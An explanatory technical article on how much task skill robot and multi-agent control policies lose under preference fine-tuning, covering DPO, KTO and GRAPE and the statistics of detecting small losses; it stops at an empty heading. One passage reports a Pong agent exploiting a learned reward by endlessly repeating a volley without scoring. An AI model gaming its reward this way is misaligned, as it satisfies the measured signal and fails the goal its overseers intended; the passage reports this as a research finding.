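# The capability cost of preference fine-tuning in robot and multi-agent control policies

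## Pretrained control policies and how preferences are used to tune them

A control policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that maps what a robot or software agent observes to its next action. Engineers often train one in two stages. In pretraining, the policy learns a task by copying human demonstrations or by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error with a reward for doing well. In preference fine-tuning, it trains further on people's judgements of which behaviour is better, so that it does the task in a way they like. The policy sometimes loses part of its pretrained skill during fine-tuning, and researchers disagree about how often this happens and why.

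*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) took a pretrained policy that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and tuned it to avoid the bottom-right of the workspace. The experiment was simulated, with a round pusher on a flat surface standing in for a robot arm. A person looked at 1,024 pairs of moments from the pretrained policy's runs and marked the one in each pair that better fit this preference. Chen and colleagues fitted a reward function to these labels and trained the policy to score highly on it. The share of test runs in which the pusher stayed out of the area rose from 0% to 100%. (The paper describes these figures as the share of runs that enter the area, which must be a mistake, since it reports the tuning as a success.) The share of runs that covered at least 90% of the target fell from 98% to 90%, and the average run grew from 58 steps to 120, out of 200 allowed.

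The fall in success rate may be due to chance. All the success rates in the paper are multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 test runs. In that case, successes fell from 49 to 45, well within what chance produces. The slowdown is stronger evidence. If failed runs last the full 200 steps, four extra failures in 50 add only about a dozen steps to the average, so the successful runs must have become much slower too. Chen and colleagues give the natural explanation that the pusher has to take another route.

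The policy could have lost something that these two numbers don't measure. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that their policy for the same pushing task could go round the block on the left or the right, choosing one side per run. Tuning that removes one of these routes leaves the policy with fewer options when the block lies awkwardly, and a test on the usual starting positions might not show the loss. So a loss may appear on the task itself, in conditions that the labels never covered, or only by comparison with what the same effort would have achieved if spent on improving task success.

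### Policies, trajectories and success

The vocabulary comes from RL, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard definitions. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, which leads to a new state. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and a segment is a continuous stretch of it. If the environment pays a reward $R(s_h, a_h)$ at step $h$, the return of a trajectory is the sum

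$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The success rate is cruder: it is the share of attempts that meet a yes-or-no test, such as the 90% coverage above. Return and success rate can come apart. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that pursue intermediate rewards and never reach the actual goal, and these would have a respectable return and a success rate of zero.

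Three kinds of pretrained policy matter here. The first, a diffusion policy, produces a short sequence of actions by removing noise from random numbers. Chi and colleagues train it by adding a known amount of random noise to action sequences from human demonstrations and having a network predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the camera image. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and subtracts the network's prediction over a number of rounds until a clean action sequence remains. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, takes a new camera image, and repeats. On a physical robot, ten rounds took about a tenth of a second. Because the starting noise is random and each round adds a little more, the same camera image can lead to quite different movements, which is how one policy can push from either side. These policies tend to be narrow, and Chen and colleagues report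 that a single task usually requires 100 to 200 demonstrations.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model has a much broader range of abilities than a policy that only pushes a block, so fine-tuning can damage far more outside the target task. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes how developers take a network that already handles images and text from the web and train it further to output robot actions. The model takes in camera images, a written instruction and, for tasks with the hands, the positions of the robot's joints. It usually returns a chunk of several future actions. Most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and OpenVLA, an openly available one, was trained on 970,000 robot episodes. The default way to adapt a VLA model is still supervised fine-tuning, meaning more imitation on the target robot. RL on experience from deployment became practical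 at scale only recently, so researchers have had little time to study how preference tuning affects these models.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in a shared environment, such as a team in a video game or a group of vehicles at a junction. Each agent follows its own policy, often with only a partial view of the scene, and the value of its action depends on what the others do. This makes tuning riskier in one respect, because an agent that becomes more cautious may do its own part just as well and still disrupt partners that were trained alongside its earlier behavior.

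### From comparisons to a tuned policy

Preference fine-tuning begins with rollouts, which are recorded runs of the pretrained policy. A person then sees two rollouts, or parts of them, side by side and picks the better one. Studies differ widely in how much of a rollout they compare. Chen and colleagues compare single states. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed clips of one to two seconds, and Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, compare whole trajectories.

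The next step turns choices into numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives each option a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B)} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players. Training adjusts a neural network until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ averaged over all pairs, with $w$ for the preferred option and $l$ for the rejected one. The result is the preference reward. Only differences between scores matter, so the model is silent on whether either option was any good. It also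 treats mistakes as vanishingly rare once the gap is wide, which real people do not live up to, and Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random.

The last step trains the policy to earn a high preference reward without moving too far from where it started. A frozen copy of the pretrained policy, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, marks the starting point, and the objective is

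$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the actions that the tuned policy takes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the tuned policy favours actions that the reference policy rarely takes. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the tuned policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The preference reward is accurate only near the behaviour that people compared, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The pushing task illustrates the first reason, since the learned reward stayed near zero in places that the pretrained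 policy had not visited.

This objective has an exact solution. For a fixed state, write out the KL term and collect everything under one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = \beta \log Z(s) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here $Z(s)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy $\pi$ appears only in the KL term on the right, which is never negative and equals zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the old one with each action's probability reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

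A robot task from Vatsa and colleagues illustrates the effect of $\beta$. The robot has to get past obstacles, and the pretrained policy passed them on the left in about 20% of runs. Suppose people prefer the left and the reward gap is one point. With $\beta = 0.5$, tuning multiplies the odds of going left by $e^2$, about 7, which raises the share of left-hand runs from 20% to 65%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the robot almost always goes left.

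Under the formula, if the choice of a whole run is treated as one decision and the reward depends only on the side, tuning multiplies the probability of every left-hand run by the same factor. The mix of skilled and clumsy runs on the left therefore stays the same, and so does the success rate there. The ideal tuned policy goes left more often, so its overall success rate can fall only if left-hand runs already failed more often than right-hand ones. Any further loss has to come from the ways real tuning departs from the ideal, such as a reward function learned incorrectly from the labels, or changes to the network that affect its behavior in states that nobody compared.

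Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets to the same optimum without training a separate reward function. Take the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s).$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. The model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(s)$ is the same for both actions because both start from the same state, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but policies:

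$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid s)}\right)\right].$$

Minimising the loss makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the current policy ranks incorrectly get the most weight. The KL penalty still applies implicitly, through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$.

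Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for language models, where each prompt gets one answer. In control, an action also affects which states come next, so Vatsa and colleagues replace the reward $r(s,a)$ with a long-run value $Q^*(s,a)$, which also counts the action's later consequences. They obtain the probability of a diffusion policy's output by multiplying the probabilities of its denoising rounds. A harder problem is that two whole trajectories do not pass through the same states. Vatsa and colleagues therefore assume that if a person prefers one trajectory, each of its steps is probably better than the step at the same moment in the other. This is a strong assumption, because a good trajectory can contain a poor action, which DPO will then train the policy to repeat.

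*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which needs only a label of good or bad for each example instead of preference pairs. The method computes $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each example and compares it with an estimate of the KL divergence between the two policies. Training pushes the log ratio above that estimate for good examples and below it for bad ones.

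### Where the task enters the objective

None of the formulas above includes the task that the policy learned in pretraining. Whether tuning still rewards that task depends on the experiment, and the literature on capability loss mixes two set-ups that should be treated separately.

In some experiments the task reward stays in the objective, and the policy maximises something like $r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{pref}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference, with or without a KL penalty. Failing at the task then lowers the policy's score, so training discourages it. Other experiments drop the task reward, and the policy maximises $r_{\text{pref}}$ alone, minus the KL penalty. If the preference only concerns where a pusher may go, a pusher that stayed in a permitted corner and ignored the block would satisfy it, and only its distance from the reference policy would lower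 its score. DPO and KTO in their standard form also belong to this second group, because their losses have no term for the task.

Chen and colleagues contrast their method with DPPO (Ren and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tunes diffusion policies by RL on the original task reward. Their own reward omits the task, which they say is why they need the KL penalty. When they made the penalty small on the pushing task, performance fell sharply. When they made it large, the policy hardly changed and so hardly followed the preference. Part of the performance drop in such an experiment comes from leaving out the task reward, so the full drop overstates how much capability is lost by following a preference.

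Preferences also differ in how closely they track task success. Some are about style. Vatsa and colleagues ask for a robot that passes obstacles on the left, or stacks the red block before the blue one and the blue before the green, and they score success separately from whether the robot did it the requested way. Other preferences are mostly about success. In many of their tests, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human rater with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true task reward. Tuning a pretrained policy on such labels should improve task performance, but an improvement would show only that training towards success raises success. Many preferences fall in between. Chen and colleagues tuned a block-stacking policy to place one block more squarely above the other. That is a matter of taste, but a well-centred block is also less likely to fall, and success rose from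 88% to 92%. With a preference for matching the blocks' orientation, it rose to 96%.

### From simulated robots to language models and back

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based RL to two independent papers from 2011, one by Akrour and colleagues and one by Cheng and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues made it work with deep neural networks in 2017. With 700 human comparisons per task, their simulated robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. The team also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. These policies started from random weights, so they had no earlier skill to lose, but one failure looks similar to a capability cost. When the reward function learned only from clips gathered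 at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

Preference learning was soon combined with pretraining. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent first on human demonstrations and then on preferences, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to text, using a pretrained GPT-2 model and a KL penalty to keep the tuned model close to it. The paper is an early and unusually open example of dropping the task reward. In experiments on continuing a passage in a given style, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. After only 5,000 labels, raters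 preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's in 86% of comparisons. The method became standard for language models, DPO simplified it in 2023, and researchers such as Chen and Vatsa have since applied it to robots again, now as a step after pretraining. The term "alignment tax" for the possible loss of capability also comes from work on language models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the concern that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones.

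## How a loss of capability is measured

"Alignment tax" suggests a single number, but a tuned control policy can gain skill in one place and lose it in another. Let $S_T(\pi)$ be the success rate of policy $\pi$ on the tuning task, and $S_U(\pi)$ its success rate on tasks or conditions that the tuning data did not cover. Call the pretrained policy $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ and the preference-tuned policy $\pi_{\text{pref}}$. Let $\pi_{\text{task}}$ be a copy of the pretrained policy that received the same amount of tuning, aimed only at task success. Then

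$$\begin{aligned}
\text{on-task cost} &= S_T(\pi_{\text{pre}}) - S_T(\pi_{\text{pref}}),\\
\text{off-task cost} &= S_U(\pi_{\text{pre}}) - S_U(\pi_{\text{pref}}),\\
\text{opportunity cost} &= S_T(\pi_{\text{task}}) - S_T(\pi_{\text{pref}}).
\end{aligned}$$

A positive cost is a loss and a negative cost is a gain.

In a hypothetical example, a pretrained policy stacks ordinary blocks in 80% of attempts and blocks of an unfamiliar size in 70%. After preference tuning, it succeeds with ordinary blocks in 84% of attempts, so the on-task cost is −4 points, which is an improvement. Its success rate with unfamiliar blocks falls to 61%, an off-task cost of 9 points. A second copy of the pretrained policy, tuned for just as long on success alone, reaches 92% on ordinary blocks, so the opportunity cost of preference tuning is 8 points. A paper that tested only ordinary blocks, before and after preference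 tuning, would report that the tuning helps and would not detect the off-task or opportunity cost.

The opportunity cost equals the on-task cost plus what task tuning would have gained, here −4 + 12. It is therefore larger than the on-task cost whenever task tuning would improve performance, and the difference is greatest for weak pretrained policies, which have the most room to improve. It is also the hardest to define precisely, because "the same amount of tuning" could mean the same number of labels, hours of human work, hours of robot time or training steps. A person can compare two short clips in seconds, while a demonstration by remote control takes much longer, so matching the hours of human work gives a quite different baseline from matching the number of examples.

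Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, come close to giving on-task and off-task results side by side. They adapted OpenVLA to simulated scenes in which they had moved an object, changed the background or given the blocks a wood texture, then tested it in both the changed and the original scenes. One baseline, DAgger, imitates a human operator's corrections and involves no preference tuning. It raised mean success in the changed scenes from 21.3% to 22.7% but lowered it in the original scenes from 39.3% to 30.7%. DPO lowered both, to 14.0% in the changed scenes and 33.3% in the original ones. The results for the original scenes may understate the off-task loss of capability, since half of the tuning trajectories were demonstrations from those scenes.

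### Stability of training and stability of motion

Researchers use "stability" in two senses. Training is stable if tuning reliably produces a good policy. It is unstable if the policy collapses, meaning that success drops towards zero partway through, or if repeated runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in training) give very different results. Motion is stable if the robot moves smoothly, doesn't hit things and doesn't take too long. The two are independent, since every training run could converge to the same jerky policy.

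Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, and a common measure is its average square over an episode of length $\mathcal{T}$,

$$J = \frac{1}{\mathcal{T}} \int_0^{\mathcal{T}} \left\| \dddot{x}(t) \right\|^2 dt,$$

where $x(t)$ is the position of the robot's hand. This has a trap for studies of preference tuning. If a robot follows the same path at half the speed, its jerk falls by a factor of 8 and $J$ by a factor of 64, so a policy that tuning has merely slowed down will look much smoother. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend a measure called SPARC instead, which uses the frequencies in the robot's speed profile and whose designers meant it to be insensitive to duration. More negative values mean rougher motion.

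Tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues show how much a robot's behavior can change while its success stays the same. In one successful run of a policy for pushing a bowl, the robot finished in 4 seconds with a SPARC smoothness value of −2.72. In another, it took 15 seconds with a value of −11.13, moving back and forth above the bowl before touching it. Two policies for placing an energy bar on a tray succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts but failed in different ways. One mostly failed to grasp the bar or dropped it, while the other picked it up every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place. Collisions with other objects did not count as failures in this test, so a policy could have knocked things over without lowering its score.

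A low success rate can also misrepresent what a policy has lost. The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute fine-tuned a broadly pretrained policy on demonstrations of single tasks in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5% of runs, substantially worse than before fine-tuning. The robot never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 runs, but this freezing disappeared when the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. The policy could evidently still turn cups over, but it often failed to start moving under the original conditions.

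Averages over training runs have a similar weakness. A mean of 85% over five seeds could come from five runs at 85%, or from four at 98% and one at 33%. Even a single policy can keep the same success rate while losing some cases and gaining others. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a simulated benchmark that runs each case with and without a change in the scene, therefore reports the share of cases solved without the change that fail with it. Counting the cases a policy solves before preference tuning but fails afterward would likewise reveal losses that are offset by gains in the overall success rate.

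### Trade-off curves

The loss of capability depends on how strongly training enforces the preference, which the preference weight $\lambda$ and the KL penalty $\beta$ control. A researcher can train a policy at each of several settings and plot task success against preference satisfaction, the share of runs in which the robot behaves as people asked. The trade-off curve connects the policies that no other setting beats on both measures. If the curve stays flat up to 95% satisfaction and then drops, a policy can follow the preference in 19 runs out of 20 with almost no loss of task success. If the curve slopes down from the start, every increase in satisfaction lowers task success.

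A fair comparison of two methods uses their success rates at equal preference satisfaction. Without the curve of success against satisfaction, a method that was tuned only lightly can look like one that preserves capability well. Suppose method A reaches 80% success with 90% satisfaction, and method B reaches 85% success with 70% satisfaction. B seems to lose less capability, but it may only have been tuned less, and A might reach 88% success if it were tuned to just 70% satisfaction.

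Chen and colleagues, whose pushing policy did badly under a small KL weight, also varied the weight for their two stacking preferences. They describe its effect on stacking success as more complex. This makes sense if the preferred behaviour itself helps with stacking, because a large weight then limits that improvement as well as any damage. They plot behaviour and success separately against the weight, so a reader cannot work out how much success is lost at a given level of preference satisfaction.

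A single tuned checkpoint (one saved copy of the network) gives only one point on such a plot, and where that point falls depends partly on when training stopped. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) compared two checkpoints from the same training run of a towel-folding policy. The one from step 10,000 succeeded in 56% of attempts and the one from step 80,000 in 92%, although their prediction errors on held-out data differed by only 16%. Testing several checkpoints and reporting the best score tends to overstate the chosen checkpoint's success rate. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 85% and each gets 50 rollouts, the best of them will score about 92% on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh rollouts removes this bias.

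Random variation between training runs is harder to average out than random variation in testing. Suppose that tuning runs with different seeds produce true success rates with a standard deviation of 5 points. Testing one run with 2,400 rollouts measures that run's success rate to within about 1.5 points, but the average over runs remains uncertain by about plus or minus 10 points. Five runs reduce this to about 4.4. One checkpoint can therefore show that a particular policy got worse, but it is weak evidence that the tuning method makes policies worse. Published intervals rarely include variation between training runs. The TRI LBM Team and *LIBERO-MAX* both state that their intervals reflect uncertainty in testing and exclude this variation.

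### How many rollouts a loss requires

Even for one checkpoint, small losses take a great deal of testing to detect. To find a fall from success rate $p_1$ to $p_2$, with a 5% two-sided significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power), each policy needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

rollouts. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a fall from 85% to 82%, the bracket is 0.275 and the denominator 0.0009, which gives about 2,400. For a fall to 75%, it gives about 250. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving the loss roughly quadruples the work. Turned round, the formula gives the smallest fall from 85% that a test of a given size has an 80% chance of detecting:

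| Rollouts per policy | Smallest detectable fall from 85% |
|---|---|
| 20 | to 47% |
| 50 | to 61% |
| 200 | to 74% |
| 250 | to 75% |
| 2,400 | to 82% |

The first row is rough, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that works poorly for small samples.

Most robot papers fall in the top two rows of the table. Snyder and colleagues say 10 to 60 trials per setting is usual. Xia and colleagues report 50 trials per simulated task and 20 per setting on a real robot. Their method raised real-world success in familiar conditions from 65% to 85%, or from 13 to 17 successes in 20 trials, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −6 to 46 percentage points. Readers often cannot calculate such an interval because papers omit the number of trials. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 state how many trials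 a success rate is based on. Of the 113, 98 define success, and no two define it in the same way.

The interval for a difference comes from adding the two sampling variances. For success rates of 98% and 90%, as in the block-pushing experiment, with 50 rollouts each,

$$0.08 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{50} + \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{50}} = 0.08 \pm 0.09,$$

or roughly −1 to 17 points. The approximation is again rough so close to 100%, but Fisher's exact test, which avoids it, agrees that the difference could be chance ($p \approx 0.2$). The data are compatible with no loss and also with a serious one. This matters for papers that conclude tuning did no harm, since failing to find a loss is different from ruling one out. To rule out a loss of more than 3 points, the whole interval has to lie below 3. If the true success rate is 85% both before and after tuning, that takes about 2,200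 rollouts per policy.

Small losses are much easier to detect in language models than in robots. MMLU, a common multiple-choice exam for language models, has about 14,000 questions. At 85% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on one model's score is about 0.6 points, compared with 10 points for a robot tested on 50 rollouts. A language model can answer all the questions unattended, whereas running 2,400 rollouts for each of two policies on a real robot would take 160 hours, at two minutes per rollout including the time to reset the scene. So when language model papers report losses of a point or two and robot papers report none, the difference may be due entirely to the precision of their tests. Even a large benchmark can miss off-task losses if it tests the wrong skills.

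### Current practice in testing robot policies

More rollouts do not correct for a change in test conditions between the two policies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from certain starting positions. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the same policy failed all 8 attempts from those positions. If they had tested a pretrained policy before the move and a tuned one after it, the whole drop would have looked like a loss caused by tuning.

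Evaluators normally interleave the policies and keep the operator blind to which one is running, so that changes in lighting, wear on the robot and the operator's attention affect all policies about equally. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the operator sets up one starting position, runs every policy from it in random order, and then moves to the next position. The TRI LBM Team used the same design for 1,800 real rollouts, and added more than 47,000 in simulation. They ran 50 real or 200 simulated rollouts per task, policy and condition, and pooled tasks for their main comparisons. They still warn that their real-robot tests may miss small effects, and that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

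Shared starting positions also make each rollout more informative. Some positions are easy for every policy and some are hard for every policy, so only the positions where one policy succeeds and the other fails help to compare them. McNemar's test uses only these disagreements, and can reach the 5% level with as few as six if all are in the same direction. For a fall from 85% to 82%, two policies whose failures were unrelated would disagree in about 28% of pairs. If they disagree in only 10%, about 870 pairs are enough to detect the fall, instead of 2,400 rollouts per policy. A tuned policy and its pretrained version should often fail in the same places, so this design is particularly well suited to measuring a loss of capability. *Mulligan* (2026) uses this method, with blinded trials from 50 shared starting positions on a real robot and five training seeds in simulation.

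Much of the newest work concerns when to stop collecting rollouts. In a conventional test, the researcher fixes the number of rollouts in advance and analyses them once. Adding rollouts when the result is unclear and testing again makes false alarms more likely. Testing at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. Sequential tests account for these repeated looks. In STEP, the method of Snyder and colleagues, the researcher sets a maximum number of rollouts and a permitted error rate, then computes beforehand which running totals of successes justify stopping at each point. STEP separated the two towel-folding checkpoints after about 20 rollouts of each, instead of the 50 collected. Small differences still require many rollouts. When OpenVLA placed a carrot on a plate in 76% of 100 attempts and Octo, another open VLA model, in 68%, no test could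 separate them. Snyder and colleagues estimate that this would take about 500 rollouts per policy, and the formula above gives 490.

STEP handles only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce N-SCORE, which accepts any score with a known range, including partial credit, smoothness and reward. It works like a series of bets. To test whether tuning caused a loss, start with $X_0 = 1$ and after each pair of rollouts set

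$$X_n = X_{n-1}\big[1 + \xi_n\,(r_{\text{pre},n} - r_{\text{pref},n})\big],$$

where the scores $r$ lie between 0 and 1 and the researcher chooses the stake $\xi_n$, also between 0 and 1, before seeing the result. If tuning caused no loss, the bets do not win on average, and the chance that $X_n$ ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can look after every pair and declare a loss as soon as it does. With a stake of 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which the pretrained policy scores 1 and the tuned policy 0 would be enough.

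Partial credit distinguishes a robot that does 90% of the job from one that never moves, even though both have a success rate of zero. On the TRI data for an apple-cutting task, 50 rollouts of each policy were not enough to settle the comparison by success alone, but N-SCORE with partial credit settled it after 29. Over five simulated tasks, it needed about 70% fewer rollouts than a fixed batch of 200 per policy. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to ranking several policies, which a trade-off curve requires. Combining a few real rollouts with many simulated ones also saves robot time, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) develops confidence intervals for this.

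The sequential tests above require independent trials. When a robot does one job after another without a reset, a dropped part in the first job can spoil the second. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, recommends treating the whole run as one observation in such cases, or modelling the dependence explicitly. Ten runs of 20 jobs each may provide much less information than 200 independent trials.

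### What a study should report

Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask every robot study to state its success criterion, the number of trials, when they took place, the starting conditions and the ways in which the robot failed. A claim about the capability cost of preference tuning needs somewhat more. At a minimum, a study should report:

- success counts for the pretrained and preference-tuned policies, both on the tuning task and in some conditions that the tuning data did not cover;
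- the same counts on the tuning task for a policy tuned only for success, with a statement of what the researchers held equal;
- preference satisfaction next to task success, at several values of $\lambda$ or $\beta$;
- the result of every tuning run, including those that collapsed, and the rule for choosing checkpoints;
- episode length, collisions and a measure of smoothness;
- an interval for each difference, and the smallest loss that the test had a good chance of detecting.

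## The view that preference tuning usually improves the task

The researchers who brought preference tuning to VLA models mainly wanted to raise success rates. They consider a capability cost the exception, because an imitation-trained policy still has a lot to learn and comparisons are a good way to teach it.

Recent tests support the first half of this argument. In *CARE* (2026), Physical Intelligence's VLA model $\pi_0$ succeeded in an average of 30.8% of real-world trials across four two-armed tasks, and stacked two cubes in only 2 of 100. In *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$* (2026), the later $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 40% of 50 real-world trials and GR00T N1.7, another recent VLA model, in 28%, even after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of the tasks.

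The second half concerns what demonstrations leave out. They show what a good attempt looks like, but not which mistakes matter. A one-millimetre error makes no difference while a robot is moving a plug towards a socket but ruins the insertion, and the standard imitation loss penalises both errors equally. Skilled demonstrators also seldom make the policy's mistakes, so their recordings contain few of the states those mistakes lead to. A failed and a successful attempt by the policy from the same starting point help with both problems. They cover states the policy reaches, and the differences between them point to the actions that decided the outcome. Preferences about something other than success can also carry some of this information, since people who want a careful or tidy robot will usually give a lower rating to a run in which it drops things.

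### GRAPE

In *GRAPE*, first posted in November 2024, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of the argument on a VLA model. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on demonstrations, had it attempt each task five times, and used the best and worst attempts as a preference pair. On the real robot, 75 attempts at 15 tasks produced a tuning set of only 30 trajectories, or one pair per task.

No person ranked the attempts. Each trajectory $\zeta$ received a score with three terms,

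$$R(\zeta) = 0.01\,\log \pi(\zeta) \;+\; 0.01\prod_i e^{-C_i} \;+\; 2\, I_{\text{success}}(\zeta).$$

The first term is higher for attempts that are more probable under the policy. In the second, $C_i$ is the cost of stage $i$. A vision-language model divides the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it and dropping it into a bowl, and GPT-4o writes a cost function for each. The safety cost rises when the robot's hand comes too close to an obstacle, and the efficiency cost rises with the length of the path. The last term adds 2 if the attempt succeeded. Zhang and colleagues say these weights make the three terms count about equally, but the printed weights cannot do this, because the middle term is at most 0.01 if costs are never negative. Tuning for different costs did change the robot's behaviour, so the code presumably scales this term differently.

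The training method, trajectory-wise preference optimization, is DPO applied to whole attempts. The log ratio of a trajectory is the sum of the log ratios of its actions,

$$\log\frac{\pi(\zeta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and training raises this sum for the better attempt relative to the worse one. The two attempts need to share only a starting state.

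Success rose almost everywhere. On four simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, it went from 28% to 43% after one round of tuning. Averaged with simulated tests on new objects, altered sizes and reworded instructions, it went from 29.5% to 43.1%, and two further rounds added less than 2 points. On a real arm, with ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, successes rose from 97 to 151 out of 300. The 95% interval for that gain runs from about 10 to 26 percentage points, counting only variation between attempts. A version that applied DPO to individual steps reached 118. (The abstract's improvements of 52% and 58% are relative increases, not percentage points.)

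Success also rose in most tests that Zhang and colleagues classify as unseen, which would mean that tuning improved off-task performance. But some of these tests may not have been off-task. The tuning set for the real robot included three button-pressing tasks and two knocking-over tasks, and the "action generalization" test has the same number of each. The result is therefore weaker evidence about tasks outside the tuning set.

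### Tuning for safety, efficiency or completion

The most informative experiment in *GRAPE* tunes the same starting policy towards three different objectives.

| Policy | Success, simulated | Collisions, simulated | Steps, simulated | Success, real | Collisions, real | Steps, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 27.5% | 66.5% | 72.7 | 34.6% | 53.3% | 142.3 |
| Tuned for safety | 37.0% | 46.0% | 74.5 | 54.3% | 29.8% | 146.1 |
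| Tuned for efficiency | 38.5% | 57.5% | 64.9 | 51.7% | 58.5% | 125.8 |
| Tuned for task completion | 42.5% | 59.5% | 70.2 | 58.5% | 38.6% | 131.7 |

Every tuned policy succeeds more often than the starting policy. In simulation, tuning for safety raises the success rate by 9.5 points, while the same amount of tuning for task completion raises it by 15. Choosing the safety objective therefore gives up 5.5 points, about a third of the gain from tuning for completion.

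The gain is better established than the opportunity cost. The simulated figures are multiples of half a point, which suggests that each comes from 200 runs. If so, the 95% interval for the 5.5-point difference is about −4 to 15 points. But the completion-tuned policy also did better than the efficiency-tuned one in simulation, and better than both on the real robot, so the best estimate is an opportunity cost of a few points.

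Two features of the experiment probably keep the loss of capability small. The ranking includes the success term for all three objectives, so the safety version also learned to prefer successful attempts. The safety preference is also only partly satisfied, with collisions in 46% of simulated runs, and stronger tuning might have reduced capability more.

### How much of the gain comes from preference?

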